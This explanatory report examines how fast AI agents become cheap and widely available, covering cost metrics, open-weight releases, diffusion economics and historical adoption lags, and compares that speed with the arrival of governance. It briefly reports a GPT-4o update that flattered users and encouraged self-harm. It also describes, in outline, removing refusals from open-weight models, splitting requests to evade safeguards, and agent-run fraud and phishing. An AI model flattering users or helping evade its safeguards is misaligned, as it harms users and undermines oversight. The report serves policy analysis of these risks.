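# How Quickly AI Agents Become Cheap and Widely Available, and Whether Governance Arrives in Time

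## What "cheap", "widely available" and "in time" mean

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or email, across many kinds of task. Until recently, such agents were used mostly by programmers and researchers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of ability has been falling several-fold a year. Cheap agents are useful to most people, but also to the few who want to organise harm, and the laws and access limits that might stop those few take time to arrive. Whether they arrive in time depends heavily on what "cheap", "widely available" and "in time" mean.

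### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on security policies for agents, describes how an agent combines the model with a set of tools and a control program called the harness. The tools are functions that either fetch information (read an email) or change something (make a bank transfer). The harness gives the model the task and the history so far, the model outputs the next tool call, and the harness executes that call and adds the result to the history. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding".

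The index that Staufer and colleagues compiled counted a system as an agent only if it could do most of a task without continuous input, handle a high-level goal (which meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions), change things on a computer rather than just converse, and cope with new and loosely worded tasks. The line between chatbots and agents is blurry in practice, because one chat window can now answer a question and then fill in a web form.

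OpenAI's Dots are an everyday example. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a Dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It monitors the user's email and calendar, flags changes the user may have missed, and browses websites on its own remote computer. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) mentions restaurant bookings, grocery orders and draft emails as tasks. Subscribers in the United States can also let a Dot pay for things, though they confirm every payment.

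The same loop that books tables can also post comments. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a well-resourced actor who uses a swarm of agents to run a coordinated influence campaign or overwhelm a public consultation. A chatbot could draft the comments, but a person would still have to submit them. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, while agents can cause it directly. Harmful coordination means joint action by several people or agents toward a harm that one person acting alone could not easily bring about. It used to require finding several willing people, but one person with enough agents may be able to do it without them.

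### Cheap per token, per task, or per hour of human work

Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a comparison of data-analysis agents, records developers' list prices on 6 October 2026. Depending on the model, a million tokens of input cost between $0.06 and $10, and a million tokens of output cost between $0.40 and $50. People probably quote these prices so often because anyone can look them up, but they are a poor guide to what a job costs.

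The trouble comes from the loop. In a standard coding agent the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every round, so the model reads its early steps again and again. If each round adds $k$ tokens, then after $n$ rounds the model has read

$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in all. With 1,000 new tokens a round, ten rounds come to 55,000 tokens and a hundred rounds to about five million. Discounts for repeated text soften the bill but do not remove the effect. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured it on 500 real software problems with eight models. Agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. When one model attempted one problem four times, the dearest run typically cost twice the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs differed thirtyfold. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, had both the highest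 token use and the lowest accuracy of the eight. A low price per token can therefore go with an expensive job. The arrangement of the work matters too: in *Same Context, Different Agents*, splitting a job among several agents multiplied the cost per task by between 1.7 and 4.0, depending on the group of models, at unchanged token prices.

Cost per finished task is closer to what a user cares about, and it has to include failed attempts. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what agents can do, reviews the possible definitions. One divides the cost of an attempt, $C$, by its chance of success, $R$, which gives the expected cost of one success if the user can keep retrying. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on office tasks. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, completed 71% of the tasks at about a third of a cent per attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed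 98% at 36 cents. Per success, Qwen3.5 cost about 0.4 cents and Fable 5 a little over 36, so counting failures reduces the cost ratio between them from roughly 120 to roughly 85.

That division counts the money spent on failed tasks but not the other harm that failures do in an office. Qwen3.5 took a harmful wrong action, such as sending an email to the wrong person, in 21% of tasks, compared with 1.9% for Fable 5. A business that loses clients this way will pay for the better model. Someone who sends fraudulent messages by the thousand may not mind the mistakes, so the cheaper agent really does save them money.

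Whether agents are getting cheaper also depends on which cost is measured. Fixed-capability cost is the price, tracked over time, of reaching one unchanging level of performance. In METR's notation, if $s_A(x)$ is the score an agent achieves with expenditure $x$, fixed-capability cost is the smallest $x$ for which $s_A(x)$ reaches the chosen score. Launch cost is the price of the best available performance when it first appears. Styles and Miller found that in June 2026 a user could beat the best office agent of 2024 for about a hundredth of its cost, while launch cost had stayed roughly stable. They estimated costs from text length, and some newer models may have seen the test's public answers in training, so the hundredfold figure is rough, but the difference between the two kinds of cost is not in doubt.

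Comparing an agent's cost with a wage requires a cost per hour. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an agent completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates an agent's "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task at its time horizon by the length of that horizon. Claude 4.1 Opus had a horizon of two hours. If it spent $10 on a two-hour task (an invented figure), its hourly cost would be $5, or $10 counting the half of its attempts that fail. This does not give a fixed exchange rate between agents and people. METR also uses an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, agents tend to do better than people on small, simple jobs and to fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder.

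For most questions about misuse, the relevant number is the cost of completing a task at a fixed level of capability, because a would-be offender rarely needs the best agent, only one that is good enough. The comparison with wages matters when the offender previously couldn't afford to hire enough people.

### Who can use an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run

"Widely available" hides just as many meanings. Sharp and colleagues separate three dimensions of access: availability, quality and quantity.

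An agent is structurally available to someone if a company sells it there, the law allows it and the infrastructure to run it exists. It is accessible if that person can also afford it, read its language and work out how to use it. Sharp and colleagues add that access to a model isn't enough, because a working agent also needs good scaffolding, which they described in August 2026 as new, complex and controlled by a few providers. That description is already out of date for ordinary errands, since a $20 subscription now includes the scaffolding, but it probably still holds for anyone who wants to run hundreds of agents on a difficult project.

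Quality covers core intelligence, speed, reliability, the ability to use tools, and disposition, by which Sharp and colleagues mean behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness in a negotiation. These can vary independently, so a cheap agent may reason well but lack access to the databases that would make it useful. A tendency to refuse harmful requests is also a disposition, and it may be the one that matters most to someone who wants to misuse an agent.

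Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce rather than owning a better tool. They also report that copies of the same agent tend to duplicate one another's output, so returns can diminish sharply, and that mixed teams do better. This limit applies to hard problems, but much less to tasks like sending ten thousand messages.

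The framework is about inequality in access to agents. To apply it to misuse, we also need to distinguish between a hundred million people using an agent that its developer can switch off and a hundred million people with their own copies. The framework treats this difference as one of several causes of unequal access.

Economists call the spread of a technology among its possible users over time "diffusion". The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country or group. Intensity of use is how much adopters use the technology, as opposed to how many have adopted it. Agents may become a general-purpose technology, which is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions, as electricity did.

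### Closed and open-weight models

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and whoever has the file can run the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and refuse it. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have been downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have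 published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses other controls besides the ability to recall it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists monitoring, filters on harmful requests and bans on abusive users among the measures that need control over access. A model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after it is downloaded, but a user with the weights can often train the refusals away, and Casper and colleagues note that people have already made thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest because a model released in one country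 becomes available in all of them.

Closed models still carry risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that users can sometimes get harmful output from them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that thieves could steal the weights, although there were no publicly documented thefts as of December 2025. Open release also has benefits. It lets researchers examine a model and lets poorer institutions adapt one they could never have trained. When hosting sites take down a harmful version, they deter many casual misusers. Keeping a model closed makes control possible, but the developer still has to exercise it.

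That control extends to any agent whose model is closed, even when the harness is free software. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those three companies could in principle have cut off most of the best-known agents at the end of 2025. But among the cheaper models in the office tests by Styles and Miller, every one that offered the best performance for its price was open-weight, so the cheapest agents for a misuser are largely ones that nobody can withdraw.

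### In time

A protective measure is in time if it applies, and somebody enforces it, before the ability it addresses is cheaply available without safeguards. Suppose a closed model gains some dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model matches it in July, and by October running the open-weight model costs little enough for a small group to afford. The ability has then been cheaply available without safeguards since October. In symbols, the measure is in time if

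$$t_{\text{enforced}} < \max(t_{\text{open}},\, t_{\text{cheap}}),$$

where $t_{\text{cheap}}$ depends on whose budget one has in mind. A rich organisation reaches it at once. If the weights leak, or the closed model's safeguards fail, the deadline comes sooner.

The gap from January to July in this example is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. This lag gives defenders a preparation window, the time they have to act before a new ability is available without the developer's safeguards. AISI applies the idea to computer security, where defenders need to fix their systems, which doesn't have to involve a law. Access control can lengthen the window. This means any limit on who may use a model or the chips behind it, such as staged release, identity checks or export licences.

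A law has four dates that are often confused: when a government proposes it, when a legislature passes it, when its obligations begin to apply, and when an authority gains and uses the power to punish breaches. If the legislature in the example passes a law in March but no regulator can enforce it until the following January, the law is three months late. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of the same name, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers, two years after the European Union's AI Act came into force. Dating the Act by its passage therefore makes European governance look much faster than it was.

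A rule can arrive in time and still be a bad one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may impose measures that do nothing or do damage, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed in the meantime.

Three timescales follow from these definitions:

- Falling cost runs from the launch of an ability to the day when a given budget buys it.
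- Spreading access runs from an ability's first users to the general public, and from closed models to open-weight ones.
- Arriving rules are a matter of governance lag, the time between a stated starting event, such as mass availability, and the date a protective rule applies and is enforced.

The length of a lag depends heavily on the event it is measured from, so that event needs to be stated. A lag measured from the invention of the telephone is decades longer than one measured from when most homes had a telephone.

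### The position in December 2026

OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December 2026, with usage limits and no date for free accounts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. In July, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on computer-attack tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, but the date for EU enforcement powers passed in August.

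Several kinds of evidence bear on how these timescales compare, and their quality varies. Economic theory can explain why technologies spread at different speeds, but it cannot predict when agents will spread. The history of earlier technologies and the rules that followed them provides dates for a few cases, which may not resemble this one. Price records show exactly what sellers charge but omit the user's own time and skill. Capability tests take place in simulated offices and networks, mostly without anyone working against the agent. Surveys and usage logs count only people who answer questions or log in, and people who misuse downloaded models have little reason to do either. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually in an artificial setting. Incident records describe real events, but only those that somebody noticed. The dates of AI rules are the easiest facts to check, provided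 it is clear which of a rule's four dates is meant.

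## Why technologies spread at the speed they do

Most new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt them, so the share of potential users who have adopted one follows an S-shaped curve over time. Economists have two main explanations for this shape. In one, people learn about the technology from other users. In the other, they wait until the price falls below what the technology is worth to them. The difference matters for AI agents because a steep fall in price speeds adoption only if people were waiting for a lower price.

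### Learning from other users

The usual formula for the S is the logistic curve, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, write as

$$Y_t = \frac{\delta_1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_2 + \delta_3 t)}}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the share that has adopted by time $t$, $\delta_1$ is the share that will adopt in the long run, $\delta_3$ is the speed of adoption, and $\delta_2$ shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches half of $\delta_1$, at $t = -\delta_2/\delta_3$. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest, and Edwin Mansfield used a similar method in 1961 on twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways.

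The simplest way to get this curve is contagion, in which people adopt after coming across someone who already has. Let $p$ be the share of adopters, and suppose that each non-adopter hears about the technology at a rate of $\lambda p$, so that news travels faster the more users there are. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \lambda p(1-p),$$

and the solution is a logistic curve with $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_3 = \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 per year, adoption takes about 4.6 years to get from 1% to 50% and another 4.6 to get from 50% to 99%. There is no price anywhere in the equation.

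*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2016) proves that contagion, in which people adopt a technology after hearing about it from earlier adopters, cannot make adoption accelerate once half the population has adopted. This holds however much people differ in how often they hear about new things. Adoption can accelerate after that point in two related models. In a social-learning model, people wait until the results of earlier adopters convince them. In a social-threshold model, they wait until enough others have adopted, whatever the results. Late acceleration is therefore evidence against contagion, but Young assumes that people meet at random, which they mostly don't, and he doesn't offer this test as a substitute for data on individuals.

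Social thresholds can also stop a technology from spreading partway. Suppose 10% of people will use an agent whatever anyone else does, another 10% will join once 10% are using it, and everyone else will wait until 30% are. Adoption stops at 20%, even if the other 80% would have been happy with the product.

If people hear about a technology from advertising or the news rather than from each other, adoption grows fastest on the first day and slows from then on, instead of following an S-curve. ChatGPT's early growth looks more like this. According to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and had apparently only reached 200 million a year later. An agent that its developer switches on for millions of existing subscribers may well follow the same pattern.

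### Waiting for the price to fall

The price explanation works even if users never talk to each other. Potential users differ in the most they would pay, and each buys once the price falls to that limit. Economists call this a rank or probit model. Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* credits the economist Paul David with showing in 1969 how differences between adopters produce S-shaped diffusion.

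An invented example gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose an agent can do some task, and the task is worth more to some people than to others. The values are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of \$500 and a standard deviation of one factor of ten. So about two-thirds of people value the task at between \$50 and \$5,000. At price $P$ the share who buy is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\log_{10}\frac{P}{500}\right),$$

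where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A price of \$50,000 is two standard deviations above the median, and about 2% of people buy. At \$5,000 about 16% buy, and at \$500 half do. Starting from \$50,000, adoption then depends on how quickly the price falls:

| Years from start | Price if it falls tenfold a year | Share who buy | Price if it falls fivefold a year | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
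| 0 | \$50,000 | 2% | \$50,000 | 2% |
| 1 | \$5,000 | 16% | \$10,000 | 10% |
| 2 | \$500 | 50% | \$2,000 | 27% |
| 3 | \$50 | 84% | \$400 | 54% |
| 4 | \$5 | 98% | \$80 | 79% |

If the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year rather than tenfold, adoption reaches the halfway point in about 2.9 years instead of 2. Adoption depends on how many tenfold steps the price has fallen, and a fivefold fall is 0.7 of a step. So if this model is roughly right, the difference between the two rates doesn't matter enormously. How much users differ matters more. If the standard deviation were half a factor of ten, a tenfold yearly fall would take adoption from 2% to 98% in two years rather than four.

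The halfway point is also too late a milestone for misuse. Suppose 10,000 people would like to commit some fraud, and the agent's value to them follows the same distribution. More than 200 of them would find it worth buying at \$50,000, when most other people would still see it as an expensive tool for specialists. Nobody knows the distribution among fraudsters, and the size of this early group depends heavily on it.

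Using an agent also takes time. Suppose every user has to spend \$200 worth of their own time setting the agent up and checking its work. The total cost then never falls below \$200, however cheap the agent gets, and adoption levels off at about 65%. Anyone tracking only the price, which keeps falling tenfold a year, would not see why adoption had stalled.

Learning and price probably both affect how fast agents spread, but they produce such similar S-curves that adoption figures alone will rarely show how much each contributes. Both curves also plot only the number of adopters, so someone who tries an agent once counts the same as someone who runs fifty all day. Fink and colleagues describe research by Diego Comin and others in which the logistic curve no longer fit once the researchers accounted for intensity of use.

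### Why a cheap technology can take decades to pay off

For a business, the \$200 of setting up and checking can become the main expense. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explained why in their 1995 theory of general-purpose technologies. Such a technology and the inventions that use it make each other more valuable. Better electric motors make it more worthwhile to design machines around them, and more such machines make it more worthwhile to improve the motors. But motor makers and machine designers work in different firms, and each firm captures only part of the benefit of its own work, so both tend to invest too little. Economists use the term "complements" for the other investments that make a technology more valuable, including new machines, training, management practices and ways of organising work.

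The standard case is the electric dynamo, which Paul David also studied. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the gains from electricity were missing from productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who installed electricity gained little until they redesigned their factories around the production line. They also had to give workers more autonomy, which required different hiring and training.

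While firms make such changes, productivity can appear to fall. For example, a firm whose 100 workers make \$10 million of goods a year might assign ten of them to rebuild its procedures around agents, reducing output to \$9 million. Official statistics would show a 10% fall in output per worker, because statisticians mostly don't count better procedures as output. Once the ten return to their old jobs, output per worker rises above its starting point if the new procedures work. This pattern is called the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the dip and recovery.

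When productivity is at the bottom of a J-curve, it is hard to tell whether it will recover. A Brookings briefing (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms were using AI, and the executives used it for about an hour and a half a week. About 90% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Firms would give these answers if they were still reorganising to use AI, or if the AI they had bought was not very useful.

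Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who helped develop the J-curve idea, thinks the recovery has begun. Exponential View (2026), a technology newsletter, reports his argument that US productivity growth of roughly 2.7% marks the move from investment to harvest. His figure depends on revised job statistics, which show fewer workers and so more output per worker. Brookings sees the same revision as a reason for caution about any near-term conclusion, which seems right for a single year of data. But if a government waited for the productivity figures to settle before deciding that agents mattered, it would be waiting for the slowest users, who need the most complements.

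### How abilities spread from the leaders to everyone else

The examples so far hold the technology still while its price falls. In AI the best systems improve at the same time, and this affects who gets a dangerous ability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a model of this with three quantities: the money $i$ that a developer spends on computing power to train a model, the number of operations $b$ that the money buys, and the performance $p$ of the trained model. They are linked by

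$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).$$

Better chips raise $f_h$ and better algorithms raise $f_a$, so the same money buys more performance every year: $f_c^{t+1}(i) > f_c^t(i)$.

This improvement has two consequences. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance over time, which benefits rich developers too.

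Some invented numbers show how the effects combine. Suppose an ability first appears in a model that cost \$100 million to train, and the cost of training a model with that ability then falls tenfold each year. A company with \$1 million can train one after two years, and a hobbyist with \$1,000 after five. By that fifth year, the leading developer's \$100 million buys as much training as \$10 trillion would have bought at the start. The developer has probably found several more abilities by then, some perhaps dangerous, and each will get cheaper in the same way.

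Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually be the first to develop a dangerous ability, but that it will still spread to others. Regulators can therefore start with a handful of companies, but they have limited time before it spreads. Large developers do not always come first. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model of the same period, and similar specialised biological tools could become dangerous without an enormous budget.

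The leaders' advantage may help with defence, since a company with the best model can look for security holes before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very good protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a worse model. The advantage also shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. If today's cheap models already write scam emails good enough to fool people, a model ten times better adds little.

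The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Leading developers have raised their budgets faster than anyone else and kept their best algorithms secret, which lengthens their lead. But hardly anyone trains the models they use. The hobbyist who would have waited five years can rent a closed model immediately, under its developer's supervision, or download an open-weight model the day it is released. The remaining obstacle is the cost of running the model, which the equations leave out because they cover only training. For individuals, the length of the preparation window therefore depends mostly on when somebody releases the weights.

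### Would more capable agents spread faster?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that agents with the right abilities would spread far faster than any earlier technology. They agree on more than these forecasts suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with a premise few people would dispute, which is that AI affects the world when people use it, not when a laboratory improves it. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to adapt, and each stage takes time.

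They add that people use AI less intensively than headlines suggest. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a later newsletter, they write that "deployment is not diffusion" and note that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. These numbers predate the personal agents now on sale, so they are a poor guide to current use. Patel doesn't deny that uptake was slow, but he disputes the reason.

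Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the pace largely to people and organisations. Much of what a business knows is not written down, workers take time to change their habits, and institutions take longer. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this kind of explanation "cope" for abilities the models lack. Borrowing an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, he says that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy without anybody redesigning it for them, and that an AI system with the same abilities could too. It would even be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a firm's entire message archive in minutes, and the firm could copy a good agent instead of risking another hire. Patel thinks firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for such workers, and that they don't because the models can't yet learn a job by doing it. He thinks learning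 at a human level may take another five to ten years.

The immigrant argument is strong against the dynamo analogy. Factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors because motors were unlike anything they already had, whereas offices already suit workers who read, write and ask questions. The argument is weaker on law and liability. A foreign surgeon, for example, may spend years requalifying. And if an AI agent steals from a client, the firm using it will probably be the one sued, whereas a human employee could be sued personally.

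Narayanan and Kapoor have the best evidence for their premise about safety. They describe a tool that the health software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already noticed. A hospital would still have to spend time checking a more capable system, even if, as Patel could argue, such a system would not make this mistake. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure.

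The last premise is that these obstacles lie outside AI systems, so improving the systems does not remove them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this premise. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present-day limits are no longer a good guide. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no amount of self-improvement lets AI bypass a regulator or an institution that won't change, although they concede in the newsletter that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

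Evidence that could settle this is scarce. Patel excepts programming from his claim that AI has not yet delivered much value, but both sides can explain the exception, because models are unusually good at programming and programmers can adopt a tool without asking many people. A better test would be an occupation in which agents could clearly do the whole job and no law prevented it, yet firms still took ten years to use them. Until there is such a case, the most plausible view is that delays from teaching agents the job should shrink as agents get better at learning, while delays from licences, liability and proof of safety should shrink much less.

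### Which of these brakes slow a lone wrongdoer?

Almost all of this argument concerns law-abiding users, and most of the obstacles it describes apply to organisations. A person committing fraud from home has no procurement department, compliance officer or workflow to redesign. If agents replace accomplices, the fraudster also doesn't have to find people and trust them. Brookings notes that firms hesitate to expand their use of AI where mistakes could cause legal, safety or reputational problems, but those risks matter much less to someone sending thousands of fraudulent messages.

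Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deploying a tool to hundreds of millions of people does not change an economy until many of them use it seriously. But serious harm may need only a few users, so it could follow deployment without wide diffusion. If only one per cent of a few hundred million people used the tool seriously, that would still be a few million users.

Harmful users may therefore adopt agents faster than firms do, and closer to the speed at which prices fall and weights become available. In *Into the mist*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects that once open-weight models are good enough to run agents, those agents will spread as far as available computing power allows.

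Some of the factors that slow adoption also apply to wrongdoers. The technology must be capable of what they want to do, and it must be reliable where one mistake would alert the police or the target. Wrongdoers also have to learn how to use it, and their need for secrecy keeps them from sharing advice as freely as office workers can, which slows adoption that spreads through contact. Competition may also hold them back. Fink and colleagues mention models in which a technology becomes less profitable as more people adopt it, and this could easily happen to a scam once inboxes are full of it.

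Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on defence to limit misuse. They doubt that developers can train a model to refuse all misuse, because harm depends on context that the model doesn't have. In a phishing attack, which tricks someone into giving away a password, the attacker might have a model collect public details about an employee and then write that employee a friendly email. Marketing departments do both every day, and the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's own program. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the attack at a later stage, with email filters, safer browsers and trained staff, and in biology by screening orders for dangerous materials. These measures work equally well whether the attacker's model is closed or open-weight.

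But most of the people who have to install such defences work in organisations, which face the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In their newsletter, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. If they are right that institutions adopt AI slowly, so will many defenders, while attackers don't have to wait. The gap between attackers and defenders should be smallest where one capable company can protect everyone at once. Google has already added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software, and an email provider can improve its filter for all its customers in a day. The gap should be largest where thousands of hospitals, schools and town councils each have to buy, approve and install the fix.

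## How long earlier technologies took to spread

The speed of adoption matters because attackers may take up agents faster than hospitals and town councils install defences. Over the last two centuries, major technologies took about forty years on average to reach a given country after their invention. ChatGPT had users in nearly every country within days of its release. Much of the difference is due to what people had to build first, so neither figure applies to AI agents without some adjustment.

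### Two centuries of adoption lags

The forty-year average comes from studies that track quantities such as shipping tonnage, telephone lines and computers in each country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. They estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years. Fink and colleagues, writing for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, added wind power, solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network, and found an average of 41 years. The three studies share a method and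 much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The averages also hide a huge range. These are some of the estimates by Fink and colleagues:

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use in developing economies (advanced = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
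| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Lags have become much shorter. In regressions by Fink and colleagues, a technology invented a century after another took about half as long to reach advanced economies and less than a third as long to reach developing ones. They summarise the trend as a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure is odd, because the only technologies from after 2000 in their data are 3G and 4G, which had average lags of 7 and 2 years.

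Poor countries were getting new technologies sooner but falling further behind in how much they used them. Across all 31 technologies, developing economies use a technology at about 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, and Comin and Mestieri found that this gap was wider for newer technologies than for older ones. When they put their estimates into a model of economic growth, these trends in arrival and use together accounted for about three-quarters of the widening of the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use mattered most in the twentieth.

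### How the estimates separate arrival from use

Nobody wrote down the year in which, say, the tractor "arrived" in Peru, so the researchers infer it from the shape of the growth in use. Leaving out some terms, their equation is

$$\ln(\text{use}) = \text{level} + \text{trend} + b\,\ln(t - \tau - D).$$

Here $t$ is the current year, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag, so $t - \tau - D$ is the number of years since the technology arrived. The logarithm makes growth fast just after arrival and slower later.

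For example, if $b$ is 1 and we ignore the trend, use grows by about 20% a year in the fifth year after arrival and by about 5% a year in the twentieth. If telephone use is growing by 20% a year in one country and by 5% in another, the telephone probably reached the first country about 15 years later. If the first country's growth later slows to 5% at a lower level of use than the second country had at that stage, the gap between those levels is the difference in intensity. The researchers adjust for income before making this comparison because richer countries buy more of most things, so half the intensity doesn't mean half as many telephones per person.

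On a graph, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down. For example, in an earlier version of the same paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) report that the curves for steam and motor ships in Britain and Indonesia are 131 years apart, while those for personal computers in the United States and Vietnam are 11 years apart. But the vertical gap is larger for computers, at a factor of about five, compared with about two and a half for ships.

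The method depends on the curve having the same shape everywhere. Comin and Mestieri tested this by letting the curvature vary, and in 94% of cases they could not reject the assumption that it matched their reference countries. They also needed data from the early, curved part of the growth, because they could not tell from a straight line when growth began.

### Have digital technologies closed the gap?

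Fink and colleagues find that adoption lags shrank much faster for technologies invented after 1990, by 5.7% for each later year of invention. They also find that developing economies have caught up in intensity of use, reaching 110% of the level in advanced economies for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. They call this evidence of leapfrogging, in which countries skip fixed telephone lines and go straight to mobile networks.

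These results are weaker than they seem, because all three technologies are mobile networks and the data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. The data therefore include a farmer who lives near a 4G mast but owns no phone. For personal computers, the data count machines, and developing economies are still at half the level of advanced economies.

The short lags may also partly reflect when the data begin. The series for 2G, 3G and 4G start 9, 6 and 3 years after invention, and the estimated lags are 8, 7 and 2 years, respectively. The series for electric cars starts 37 years after invention, and their average lag is also 37 years. The method doesn't force the two numbers to match, but such close matches make it hard to be confident that the estimates measure when the technologies arrived.

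Adoption lags vary more by technology than by country. Differences between technologies alone explain 58% of the variation, while differences between countries explain 28%. So it helps to know what kind of technology an agent resembles, and the next two cases are about as far apart as any.

### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers were probably running machines on it a year later. Yet in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Their share reached 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David used this delay to suggest why measured productivity had grown so slowly despite rapid advances in microelectronics and communications.

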